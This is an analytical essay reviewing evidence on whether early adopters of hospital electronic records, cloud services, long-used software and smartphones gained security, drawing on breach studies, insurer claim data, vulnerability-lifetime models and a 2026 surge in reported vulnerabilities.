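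Choi, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Assessing the impact of health information exchange on hospital data breach risk*, found nearly the opposite. They too used difference-in-differences, on 4,936 hospitals from 2010 to 2017. Three years after a hospital began sharing records electronically, its yearly chance of a breach involving computer systems was 0.672 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Sharing with outside providers through an exchange organisation raised the risk in the long run, but sharing within the hospital's own group did not.

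The studies counted different things over different periods. Choi and colleagues counted only computer breaches, and their data include years when hacking was rising fast, so defences that were good enough in 2012 may have been inadequate by 2017. Even so, their result doesn't fit well with the idea that hospitals become safer by using a system, because by the third year a hospital ought to have been past its beginner's mistakes. It suggests that hospitals may learn to protect a system more slowly than attackers learn to break into it.

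### How digital, or how long?

*Data Breach Locations, Types, and Associated Characteristics Among US Hospitals* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) examined the 215 large breaches that 185 hospitals reported between October 2009 and July 2016. Hospitals with sophisticated IT, defined as one of the top two scores on an eight-step scale from paper charts to a complete electronic system, were not significantly more or less likely to have had a breach. Breaches were much more strongly associated with a hospital's size and type. The odds of a breach were about five times as high at teaching hospitals as at the general and other hospitals in the comparison, and about a third as high at small hospitals as at large ones.

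The timing of the data weakens this comparison of more digital with less digital hospitals. The technology scores date from 2015, but the breaches go back to 2009, so a hospital that lost a box of paper files in 2010 and then went digital would count as a more digital hospital with a breach. If some hospitals modernised because of a breach, that would also hide any protection the technology gave. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* describes another study from 2018, of more than 6,000 health care facilities, in which heavier use of electronic records was associated with a higher risk of breaches.

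Gabriel and colleagues' counts are more informative than their regression. Paper and X-ray films were the most common source of breaches, at 65 hospitals. Breaches of network servers occurred at only 10 hospitals, but those 10 exposed the data of 4.6 million people. Because a thief can carry only a limited amount of paper, going digital may change the size of breaches more than their number, and studies that record only whether a hospital had a breach will miss most of the harm. The federal list also omits breaches below a size threshold, such as the theft of a folder with forty patients' notes, which makes paper look safer than it is.

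In *Effects of Digitalization on Cybersecurity of U.S Hospitals*, Lu and Tanriverdi (2025) studied 5,345 hospitals over a longer period, from 2009 to 2017. They found that the likelihood of a breach rose as hospitals went from low to moderate use of digital technology, levelled off, and then declined among the most digital. The peak was higher and came later in urban hospitals than in rural ones. Microsoft's researchers proposed a similar tipping point for countries, but had weaker evidence for it.

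The curve describes how much technology hospitals used, so it doesn't show that individual hospitals got into trouble, learned and became safer. A rich hospital that bought everything in 2014 would sit at the safe end with hardly any experience. The most digital hospitals may also have had the most money for security. In Europe, at least, going digital did not reliably bring better defences. *European Hospitals' Transition Toward Fully Electronic-Based Systems* (Uwizeyemungu, Poba-Nzaou and Cantinotti, 2019) used a 2013 survey of 1,723 hospitals to sort them by security practices such as encrypting data. Of the mainly electronic hospitals, 36.6% were in the strongest group, compared with 21% of the mainly paper ones. With size, budget and other characteristics accounted for, a hospital's progress away from paper explained only about another 3% of the variation in security.

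### Early against late hospitals

None of these studies compares early and late adopters of electronic records, but Angst and colleagues come closest. They followed over 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and used a statistical model to divide them into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. It levelled off after 2006 in one group and kept rising in the other. They also scored each hospital on how rare its technology was among other hospitals, treating those with rare systems as early adopters. Each extra point on this score lowered the odds of being in the rising group by about 7%.

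Angst and colleagues argue that early adopters build technology into their daily work, while many late adopters buy it to look respectable. That may be right, but they inferred it from the breaches without observing how anyone used the systems. Their score covers dozens of technologies, and a hospital could score well by buying one in 2012 that few others had. The model also estimates that the groups' chances of a breach differed by 38 percentage points by 2013. Only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year, so either the group whose risk rose was tiny or the model overstates the rise.

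Researchers could use existing records to compare early and late adopters, but only on the same date. They could not compare hospitals after equal years of use, because a hospital that adopted in 2005 spent its first four years under the old reporting rules. They would also have to match hospitals carefully by size, because large hospitals were more likely to have electronic records and have more breaches anyway. Even in 2019, 95% of large hospitals had at least a basic electronic record system, compared with 73% of small ones, according to *Pre-pandemic assessment*.

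The small number of early adopters also makes them hard to compare with late adopters. If 9.4% of some 4,700 hospitals had electronic records in 2008, there were about 440 early adopters. At the 2010 breach rate of roughly 2% a year, they would have about nine breaches a year in total. If they were a quarter safer than the late adopters, it would take around seven years of data to distinguish the difference from chance.

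## Did moving to the cloud early make organisations safer?

When hospitals first replaced paper with electronic records, they usually kept them on servers in their own buildings. Cloud computing means renting storage, computing power or software from a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which runs it in its own data centres and delivers it over the internet. *Threats in Healthcare Cloud Computing*, a briefing from the US health department (HHS), defines a public cloud as open to any customer, a private cloud as serving one organisation, and a hybrid cloud as a combination of the two.

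The provider and the customer divide the security work, which the industry calls shared responsibility. Suppose a hospital stores its X-rays with Amazon. Amazon guards the buildings, replaces failed disks and patches the software that runs the storage. The hospital decides which accounts can open the X-rays, and if it opens them to the whole internet by mistake, Amazon's measures don't protect them. With hosted email, the provider also patches the mail program, but the customer still chooses who gets an account and whether a password alone is enough to log in. HIStalk, a trade blog on hospital computing, calls it a common misconception that a cloud is secure by default because its provider is secure.

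If organisations became safer in the cloud, either cloud providers or their customers could have learned to improve security, but only what customers learned would give early adopters an advantage.

### Hospitals that moved their files

Li, Kettinger and Yoo (2024), in *Dark Clouds on the Horizon?*, examined how hospitals' breaches changed after they began using cloud storage, separating short-term from long-term effects. Their adoption data, which they believe mostly capture public cloud storage, came from HIMSS, the trade body whose database the studies of electronic records also used.

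They first matched hospitals that adopted cloud storage with similar hospitals that had not. To choose which characteristics to match on, they started with a long list and dropped those that did not help predict adoption. They dropped the number of breaches in the previous three years, so hospitals were probably not moving to the cloud in reaction to breaches.

Li and colleagues used instrumental variables to deal with differences that matching misses, such as a new manager who both buys cloud storage and tightens security. Kim and Kwon relied on the same idea, studying adoption that outside circumstances had encouraged. Such a circumstance, called an instrument, works a little like a lottery, provided it affects breaches only through adoption. Li and colleagues based their instruments on how many nearby hospitals used cloud storage.

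As a made-up example, suppose 40% of hospitals adopt cloud storage in districts where it is popular, and 20% adopt it elsewhere. Suppose also that 3% of hospitals have a breach in the districts where it is popular, compared with 2% elsewhere. Those districts then have 20 more adopters and one more breach per 100 hospitals. If the popularity of cloud storage in a district affects breaches only by encouraging adoption, then adoption raises a hospital's risk of a breach by 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percentage points.

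The weak point is the assumption that neighbours' choices affect a hospital's breaches only through the hospital's own move to the cloud. Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, found that American hospitals tend to follow local market leaders in choosing technology, and that sharing a vendor with other large hospitals raises a hospital's risk of a breach. Marti mainly studied electronic record systems, but if the same is true of cloud storage, neighbours' choices affect a hospital's breaches directly and the instrument is biased.

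Li and colleagues found that external breaches, such as hacking, and accidental breaches by staff both became more likely soon after hospitals adopted cloud storage. The increase in external breaches then shrank until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accidental breaches fell further, and in the long run hospitals with cloud storage had fewer of them than comparable hospitals without it. Cloud storage was not significantly associated with malicious breaches by insiders. Kwon and Johnson found that accidental breaches also rose and then fell after hospitals certified their use of electronic records.

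The result for external breaches is weaker than the result for accidents. The effect may have become statistically insignificant because it disappeared, or because too few hospitals had used the cloud for long enough to measure it. Even if it disappeared, hospitals that moved early faced some years of extra risk and then only returned to the level of risk they would have had without the cloud.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to managers' limited attention. At first, managers concentrate on making sure that files arrive intact and doctors can open them, which leaves less attention for security. Once the new storage runs smoothly, they can turn to securing it. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, adopters did improve with experience. But the direct evidence comes from published interviews with technology executives, which Li and colleagues found through Google and present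 as anecdotal. They did not measure what the hospitals' managers focused on.

The providers were also improving during those years. A hospital that adopted cloud storage in 2012 reached its fourth year in 2016, when its provider also had four more years of experience. Comparing the first years of early and late adopters would separate the two explanations. If the 2016 adopters had as many extra breaches in their first year as the 2012 adopters had in theirs, each hospital had to learn for itself. If they had fewer, they benefited from lessons that other hospitals or the provider had already learned.

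Menon, Jung and Ngac (2024), in *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare*, reached a more favourable result. Using HIMSS data from 2011 to 2017, they found that hospitals that adopted cloud applications were less likely to have a breach. They describe the finding as preliminary, and it doesn't separate early effects from late ones. The finding may still be compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because a finished application leaves the hospital less security work than cloud storage does. That would suggest the improvement came from the provider.

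### What insurers see

Cyber insurers know which products their customers run and which customers make claims. They lose money if they misjudge the risk, so they have a reason to measure it well. But many also sell security services. At-Bay, an American insurer that publishes unusually detailed figures, is one of them, so its advice to buy round-the-clock monitoring is partly advertising.

For At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024), the insurer compared claims that began with an email at businesses that used no additional email security product:

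| Email system | Who runs it | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Google | 0.053% |
| Microsoft 365 | Microsoft | 0.168% |
| Microsoft Exchange | The customer | 0.180% |

These figures give little support to the cloud in general, although At-Bay uses them to recommend moving to cloud email. Businesses that ran their own Exchange servers had a claim rate only 7% higher than businesses that paid Microsoft to run their email. That difference could easily be due to chance, because claims are rare. If the claim rates are yearly, the average rate of 0.116% would mean only about 64 claims in the whole data set, which covers about 55,000 policy-years.

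The difference between the two cloud services is much larger. At-Bay suggests that attackers may prefer Microsoft 365 because more businesses use it, and that Google turns on many protections by default, such as scanning for phishing, that customers of other services may have to turn on themselves. The kind of business that chooses Google may also matter. If the defaults explain the difference, new customers are as well protected as old ones. But the advantage is not permanent. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* reports that claims at businesses using Google tripled in a year, as attackers sent well-written requests for payment with no suspicious links for a scanner to catch. Google's customers still had 29% fewer claims than average, while Microsoft 365's had 13% more.

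The case for the cloud is stronger for remote access. A virtual private network (VPN) lets employees connect securely to an office network from elsewhere. Many businesses run their VPN on a device in their own building, which has to be reachable from the internet, so attackers can reach it too. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. At-Bay found that businesses with an on-site VPN device were 3.7 times as likely to suffer such an attack as businesses with a cloud-based VPN or no VPN. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) traces 73% of ransomware claims in 2025 to VPNs, up from 38% in 2023. One criminal group, Akira, accounted for more than 40% of the ransomware claims in 2025, mostly by attacking devices made by SonicWall.

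The figure of 3.7 probably overstates what a business would gain by switching. The comparison group includes businesses with no VPN, some of which may have no office network worth attacking. Larger businesses may also be more likely to own these devices, and they suffer more ransomware. In At-Bay's 2025 data, businesses with revenue above $100 million suffered ransomware about 4.5 times as often as those with revenue below $25 million, although the insurer maintains that a $10 million company and a $200 million company share the same risk if they share the same remote access tools. TechRadar reports that At-Bay adjusted for how common each product was, but this adjustment doesn't correct for business size.

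Adam Tyra, At-Bay's security chief for customers, attributes the difference to poor maintenance. He told The Register that many organisations can set up these devices securely, but "far fewer can maintain them properly over time". They miss patches and leave old settings in place. On this account, security gets worse the longer a business owns the device, which counts against the idea that organisations learn security by deploying technology. A cloud provider avoids the problem by patching the service centrally, which At-Bay says leaves "no laggards".

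Other insurers give similar advice about email. Writing for the insurer Coalition, Andersen (2025) says in *It's Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange* that businesses which expose their own Exchange servers to the internet are "significantly more likely" to have an incident, but gives no figure. Microsoft stopped supporting the 2016 and 2019 versions in October 2025, apart from a six-month paid extension. Even a business that had run its own server competently for years then had to replace it or go without patches. Chubb's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Q3 2025* (2025) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also urged organisations to retire the old servers.

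### More cloud services and more breaches

CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, found that companies with more data breaches used more cloud services on average. *More Cloudy, Less Chance of Data Breach?* compared 5,409 companies around the world using breach data from July 2015 to June 2020. Companies with no recent breach ran 7.1 cloud services on average, those with a first breach in the final year ran 12.3, and those with several breaches ran 31.6. CyberCube warns that this correlation doesn't show that cloud services caused the breaches.

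Size alone could produce such a pattern. Suppose 900 small companies each run 5 cloud services and 100 large ones each run 40. If 2% of the small companies and 14% of the large ones have a breach, and cloud services don't affect the risk, the 32 breached companies will run about 20 cloud services on average and the other 968 about 8. The sevenfold difference in risk is realistic, since At-Bay's largest customers made claims of all kinds nearly seven times as often as its smallest in 2025.

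CyberCube drew its sample to reflect the distribution of company revenues, but its summary doesn't compare the sizes of the three groups. Breaches could also lead to cloud use, because a company that has just had one may buy cloud services to improve its defences. And the number of services a company runs doesn't show when it started using them, since a company with 30 services could have adopted them all in the previous year.

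Cloud services do bring the risk that an attacker will break into the supplier, and customers can do little about it. Mishra's *Managing Cyber Risk* reports almost 700 cyber incidents at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American public companies, in the two years to January 2024. A third of them involved a supplier or other third party, and these were more likely to affect large numbers of people. At-Bay attributes a smaller share, 14% of its cyber claims in 2025, to its customers' vendors and clients. The figures are hard to compare, since public companies are larger than most of At-Bay's customers and probably have more suppliers. Neither figure is limited to the cloud.

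Supplier incidents also tend to come in clusters. At-Bay's claims from ransomware attacks on vendors and customers fell sharply in 2025 because no attack matched the scale of the 2023 attacks on users of MOVEit, a program for transferring files, or the 2024 attack on CDK Global, which makes software for car dealers. An organisation that goes years without a supplier incident may therefore have been lucky rather than good at choosing suppliers.

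Marti explains that concentration makes this worse because an attacker who has found a way into a product can reuse it against other customers with almost no extra effort. Each new customer therefore makes the product a slightly more attractive target, which raises the risk for everyone already using it. Late adopters of a popular cloud service get a more mature product but also join a larger target, and early adopters who stay with the service share that risk. Marti found that hospitals didn't learn to choose safer suppliers, and that they responded little to known vulnerabilities in the products they were choosing between.

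### Capital One and Amazon's defaults

Capital One was one of the first large American banks to commit to the public cloud. In March 2019 an intruder who had once worked for Amazon's cloud business copied data on about 106 million people from storage the bank rented from Amazon. Most of these people had applied for credit cards.

Capital One had badly set up its firewall, a program that screens requests from the internet, and the intruder got in through it. Machines rented from Amazon could request temporary credentials, which work like short-lived passwords, from an internal address. The intruder made the firewall request these credentials and send them back. They should have allowed little beyond screening requests, but Capital One had given the firewall permission to list and read stored files. The bank found out in July, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on a public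 website.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. It found that in about 2015 the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving its systems to the cloud, and had then been slow to correct the problems. This fits Li and colleagues' idea that managers attend to security late. But after four years of using the cloud, Capital One still had not caught up, even though it had far more money and technical staff than most hospitals.

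Amazon said that its systems had worked as designed and that the customer had made the mistake. Under shared responsibility, that was correct. But in November 2019 Amazon introduced a new version of the credential service that blocks most attacks of this kind. It requires a program to get a token first, using a type of request that a tricked firewall usually can't send.

The new version was optional at first, so it protected only customers who knew about it and changed their settings. Amazon made it the default for newly released types of rented machine only in 2024, five years after the breach. A company that started renting those machines then got the protection even if it had never heard of Capital One, while a company with machines set up in 2016 might still have been using the old version. Amazon learned from an early adopter's failure, and late adopters benefited more easily than other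 early adopters did.

### Microsoft's stolen key

Microsoft's own mistakes led to the 2023 intrusion into its hosted email. When someone logs in to the service, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Intruders whom the US government linked to China obtained one such key and used it to forge tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts such as Outlook.com, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that the forged tokens also opened the mailboxes of companies and governments. The intruders read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

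The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused an outage. Other large cloud providers replaced theirs automatically. Microsoft could not establish how the intruders had obtained the key. The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. By then, Microsoft had been running email for other organisations for well over a decade.

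Better passwords or settings could not have prevented this intrusion, so experience with the service did not protect customers, but it did help with detection. The State Department had paid for more detailed records of who was opening its mailboxes, and its security staff had written an alarm for unusual access. The alarm went off in June 2023, about a month after the intrusion began, and the department alerted Microsoft, which had not detected it. Victims with the standard service lacked the records needed to do the same.

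Microsoft then blocked the stolen key and fixed the flaw in its checks for every customer. Under pressure from the US government, it also agreed to include the more detailed records in its standard service at no extra charge. A business that signed up in 2024 got all of this from the start, although it still needed someone to read the records.

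## Does software become safer the longer it is used?

Attackers breached Microsoft's hosted email in 2023 despite the company's long experience, but one service is weak evidence about software in general. Many developers keep dated records of every change to their code, so researchers can trace flaws back to the version that introduced them. If use reveals flaws, a program that many people have run for twenty years should have few left, and anyone who adopts it late should get the safest version yet.

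### How a flaw comes and goes

Suppose in 2015 a programmer forgets to limit the length of file names, so a very long name spills into memory the program needs for something else. An attacker who knew this could write a file name to take over the computer. In 2019 a researcher notices the mistake and tells the developer privately. The developer writes a fix and publishes it with a description of the flaw. A hospital that runs the program installs the fix six months later.

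A programmer introduced this flaw, a researcher found it, the developer fixed it and then disclosed it publicly, and the hospital patched its own copy. Researchers commonly give developers 90 days to publish a fix before disclosing a flaw themselves. If an attacker finds the flaw first, attacks can begin before the developer knows about it. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which such attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

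A patch protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. In large organisations, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the computers that need it.

A flaw's lifetime is the time from its introduction to its fix. It depends on developers and the people who report flaws to them, while most adopters control only when they install the fix. Software can therefore become safer while many of its users remain exposed.

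### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) identified which version had introduced each of the 140 vulnerabilities found in it over the seven and a half years from May 1998. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version they studied. At least 61% of the code in the last version also dated from the first, so the old code had about as many of the flaws as its size would suggest.

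People found fewer of these old flaws over time, with 58 reports in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the report dates and estimated that reports had slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42. They also estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws, which would leave about 40 undiscovered. Of the flaws that people did find, half went undiscovered for more than two and a half years.

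Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may have come from a loss of interest. They chose OpenBSD partly because its developers worked so hard at removing flaws. If it had shown no decline, less careful projects presumably would not have shown one either. The decline they found may come more from that work than from years of use. Eric Rescorla had earlier looked for a similar decline in four other operating systems and found no convincing one in three of them, though his dates for when each flaw began were less reliable.

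In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the history of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities to 2020, bringing the total to 263. They added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of the web browser Firefox. For each release, they divided the number of vulnerabilities ever found in it by its lines of code. This density fell fairly steadily in both products.

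They then calculated the density for only the code that was new in each release, and it rose and fell without a clear trend. This evidence suggests that OpenBSD and Firefox became safer because people kept removing old flaws, not because developers learned to write new code with fewer. Developers of both products kept making the same kinds of mistake, especially in handling memory, as in the file name example.

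Firefox has far more users than OpenBSD, and its flaws came to light sooner. In the first nine years of each product, the average flaw lasted 549 days in Firefox and 1,227 days in OpenBSD. But for most of that time, Firefox had nearly ten times as many known flaws per line of code. Greater scrutiny could explain both differences, since Firefox's developer pays people who report flaws, and more researchers and attackers want to examine a popular browser. The comparison can't isolate the effect of popularity, however, because the products differ in so many other ways.

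### Attackers learn too

Software engineers traditionally expect a program to be at its worst just after release, when the easiest mistakes are still in it. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that security flaws don't follow this pattern. For 700 releases of 38 popular programs, the study measured how long it took for the first exploitable flaw to become public, and how much longer it took for the second. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median wait for the first flaw, which Clark and colleagues call a honeymoon, was 110 days.

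If flaws turned up at random at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second in half of cases, so 62% is a fairly modest effect. The effect also depends on what counts as a first flaw, because some new releases contained flaws already made public in an earlier version. When Clark and colleagues took these into account, the typical first wait was no longer than the second. Even that result contradicts the traditional expectation that the first wait should be shorter.

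Clark and colleagues think attackers need time to get to know a program. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a new release had also affected earlier versions. Such flaws can hardly have been easy to find, since nobody had found them before the new release. The honeymoon was also relatively shorter for these inherited flaws than for flaws in new code. Programmers reuse old code partly because they believe it is well tested, but attackers have also had the longest time to study it.

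The 77% figure from Clark and colleagues' study is good evidence that old code still contains serious flaws, but it isn't good evidence that old code is more dangerous than new code, because most of the code in a new release is old. Each OpenBSD release in Ozment and Schechter's study kept between 86% and 98% of the code from the previous release. If the programs in Clark and colleagues' study were similar, old code had fewer first flaws than its share of the code would suggest.

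In Clark and colleagues' figures, whether Windows Vista looks safer than Windows XP depends on the comparison. Vista had 66 vulnerabilities in its first year, while XP, then six years old, had 119, a difference Microsoft credited to its safer way of developing software. But XP had only 28 in its own first year, so Vista looks less safe when the two are compared at the same age. More people were probably hunting for flaws in Windows by Vista's time, so neither comparison measures only the quality of the code.

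### How both findings can hold

The number of flaws people find in a month depends on how many there are and how likely people are to find each one. Suppose a new program has 100 flaws. In the first three months, hardly anyone knows the program well, and people find 1% of the flaws, which is one. In the next three months, they know where to look and find 4% of the remainder, or about four. If they keep finding 4% of what is left every three months, the number of reports slowly falls, and half the flaws are gone after a little over four years.

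Clark and colleagues measured the start of this process, when attackers and researchers were learning faster than developers could remove flaws. Ozment and Schechter followed one set of flaws for much longer, long enough for the removal of flaws to begin to matter more.

An early adopter of such a program might have a few quiet months and then the worst period. A late adopter would miss both and get a program with fewer flaws, but would face attackers who already knew it well. Each new version that adds a lot of code restarts the process for that code.

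### The half-life of a flaw

The simplest model of how flaws disappear treats them like radioactive atoms. If a program starts with N₀ flaws and the half-life is h years, the number left after t years is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 2.5 years, 100 flaws become 50 after two and a half years, 25 after five, and about 6 after ten.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated the half-life from 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including Firefox and Linux. They usually could not tell exactly when a flaw had been introduced, so they estimated its age from the age of the lines that developers changed to fix it. They checked this method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was known. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years. The half-life in this model is 0.69 times that, or about 2.9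 years.

Average lifetime and half-life are easy to confuse. Google simulated how flaws would decline in code like its own, assuming an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which corresponds to a half-life of only 1.7 years. The table shows how many flaws would be left in each case.

| Time since introduction | Half-life of 2.5 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues (2.9 years) | Google (1.7 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
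| 2.5 years | 50% | 54% | 37% |
| 5 years | 25% | 30% | 14% |
| 10 years | 6% | 9% | 2% |

Google concluded that developers can leave most old code alone, apart from fixing bugs, and focus on writing new code in safer programming languages. It credits this approach with a large fall in one class of flaws in Android.

The formula applies to code that nobody changes, because new code brings new flaws. It also assumes that people search equally hard every year and that every remaining flaw is equally easy to find. If people find the easy flaws first, the decline slows and the remaining flaws last much longer than the half-life suggests. This may have happened in OpenBSD, where Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models did not fit. In the model that did fit, the decline slows over time. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the exponential model fit well, but only for lifetimes of up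 to about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

Their half-life estimate may also be too short. Projects that add more code every year always have many young flaws to find, which lowers the average age of the flaws they fix. If the number of new flaws doubled every six years, in line with the growth in code that Google assumed, an average age of 4.1 years would imply a half-life of about 5.4 years instead of 2.9. More fundamentally, the estimate includes only flaws that someone eventually found, and nobody knows how long the rest last.

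Delayed discovery also weakens Shi and colleagues' evidence that OpenBSD and Firefox became safer, because they could count only the flaws found by 2020. Given an average flaw lifetime of 4.1 years, people would by then have found about 91% of the flaws in a release from 2010, but only 22% of those in a release from 2019. Even if the two releases were equally flawed, the later one would look four times as safe. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the last few releases, but it also affects earlier ones. The same bias should have made recent new code look safer too, yet that code showed no clear improvement, which strengthens their conclusion that developers had not learned to write safer code.

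### The surge of 2026

The assumption of a steady search for flaws failed in 2026, after AI tools that read code to look for them had become much better and more widely available. By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In February, forecasters at FIRST, an association of security teams, had expected about 60,000 for the year but gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, Computer Weekly reported.

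VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some of the organisations that issue CVE numbers were clearing backlogs, and that many open-source projects were getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Some entries may not be vulnerabilities. Jericho's *what do 2025 cve numbers mean* (2026) explains that Linux kernel developers assign CVE numbers to ordinary bugs, reasoning that any bug could turn out to affect security.

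Vulnerability records rarely include the date when the flaw began, so it is hard to count how many of the 100,000 were in long-used code. The number of new vulnerabilities did rise in long-used products. AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026) reports that by mid-May, VulnCheck had found increases of 563% for Chrome, 170% for Apache and 157% for Mozilla, which makes Firefox. But old products also contain new code, and in the project on which Chrome is based, the average flaw in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data had lasted only about two years.

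Lbath and colleagues provide better evidence, because they looked at the age of the flawed code wherever it was known. They found that in 2026 people reported severe flaws at least ten years old in widely used code several times more often than before. The decay model can't produce this result, because the number of ten-year-old flaws can't have jumped in a year. People must have become much better at finding them.

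The size of the increase also casts doubt on the model's estimate of how many old flaws there are. If flaws last 4.1 years on average, people find about 22% of the remaining ones each year. If reports of old flaws quadrupled, people would find 86% of them in a year, and if reports rose fivefold, they would find more than the estimated total. Either old flaws will nearly run out in 2027, or there were many more of them than the earlier record suggested.

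Experience with fuzzers, an older kind of tool, makes the second possibility more likely. Fuzzers feed other software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and open-source developers widely used improved versions from about 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers to find a batch of very old flaws in Linux and then mostly young ones, but did not find this pattern. A researcher used fuzzing to find a batch of flaws in Linux's USB software in 2017 and another in 2019, and a separate team then found more with a different technique. Each improvement in the tools revealed old flaws that the previous ones had missed.

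The surge is strong evidence that wide use had not already exposed most of the flaws. Use revealed the faults in the factory machines that von Hippel and Tyre studied, but ordinary use is a poor way to find vulnerabilities. A program that mishandles a 5,000-character file name works normally for everyone who never enters one. Wide use makes software safer mainly by giving skilled people a reason to examine it, and before 2026 there were too few of them to examine most code closely.

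Finding more flaws does not necessarily make software less secure, because the flaws already existed and developers can now fix them. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a steady share of vulnerabilities, about 1.4%, but a steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited vulnerabilities. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's researchers, who evidently use a narrower definition, counted 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers also found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study published patches and exploit the flaws they reveal.

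Adopters who install fixes quickly therefore have the most to gain from the surge, and those who can't are worse off than before. For example, some laboratories that run particle accelerators with EPICS, a long-established control system, go years without updating it because they would have to stop their experiments. In October an AI system took less than four hours to find four flaws in EPICS that were between 14 and 32 years old, according to a security consultant quoted in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026).

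## Did mobile phones avoid the mistakes of the personal computer?

Laboratories that run decades-old control systems have to live with decisions made before anyone expected today's attacks, but smartphone designers could start again. Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007, and the first phone with Google's Android followed in 2008. By then, personal computers had suffered from viruses for more than twenty years, so phones are a good test of whether a later technology benefits from the mistakes of an earlier one.

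### What the designers changed

On a typical Windows computer of the early 2000s, a program could do almost anything the user could, so a free screensaver could read the user's letters, record passwords and install other programs. To see what phones changed, suppose someone writes a torch app that secretly copies people's contacts.

The phone runs the torch app in a sandbox, which keeps it away from the operating system and from other apps' data, including the banking app's. Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, consider the sandbox the best place to stop an attack, because it works wherever the app came from and even if the app downloads malicious code later.

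The app needs permission to reach anything sensitive outside the sandbox, such as the owner's contacts. A torch app has no obvious use for contacts, so a careful owner may refuse. An app also needs permission to install other apps. Until August 2017, Android had one switch for this, and turning it on for one source outside the official store turned it on for all of them. Owners now decide separately whether each app can install others, according to *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020), a study of how unwanted apps spread.

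Developers sign each app with a secret key, and the phone accepts an update only if the same key signed it. This prevents a stranger from replacing a bank's app with a doctored version. The signature doesn't show that the developer is honest, since developers issue their own certificates. The protection also fails if the key is not secret. In 2019, 1.83 million of the 12 million devices in the study had apps signed with sample keys that anyone can download with Android's source code.

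The official store, Google Play, checks apps before offering them and removes those that turn out to be malicious. Automatic updates are supposed to repair flaws in apps and in the phone's own software.

Windows already had automatic updates and signed programs by 2007. But its users owned thousands of older programs that relied on unrestricted access to the computer, and strict rules would have broken many of them. Phones had no old programs to protect, so their designers could apply the rules to every app from the start.

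### Are phones cleaner?

Nokia sells network operators software that looks for malware in their traffic. According to Verdict, Nokia estimated that 0.68% of mobile devices were infected each month in the first nine months of 2017, compared with 6.2% of home networks. Nokia's *Threat Intelligence Report 2021* put the rates at 0.12% for mobile devices and about 2.5% for home networks.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because Nokia counted mobile devices individually but each home as a whole. If homes have ten connected devices, each with a 0.12% chance of infection, about 1.2% of homes will have at least one infected device. The home rate of 2.5% is only about twice that, and the spring 2020 rate of 1.1% would leave no gap. The home figures also come only from North America and include phones that use the home's wifi.

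*How Did That Get In My Phone?* used records from an antivirus company's customers between June and September 2019. It classed an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it as malware or as a lesser nuisance, such as aggressive advertising. In those four months, 18.3% of devices encountered an unwanted app. The figure was 10% under a stricter definition and 24% under a looser one. An earlier study had found that 15% of the Windows computers at one large company had a similar encounter during four months of 2014. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* concludes that Android, despite its extra protections, was no better than Windows at keeping out unwanted software.

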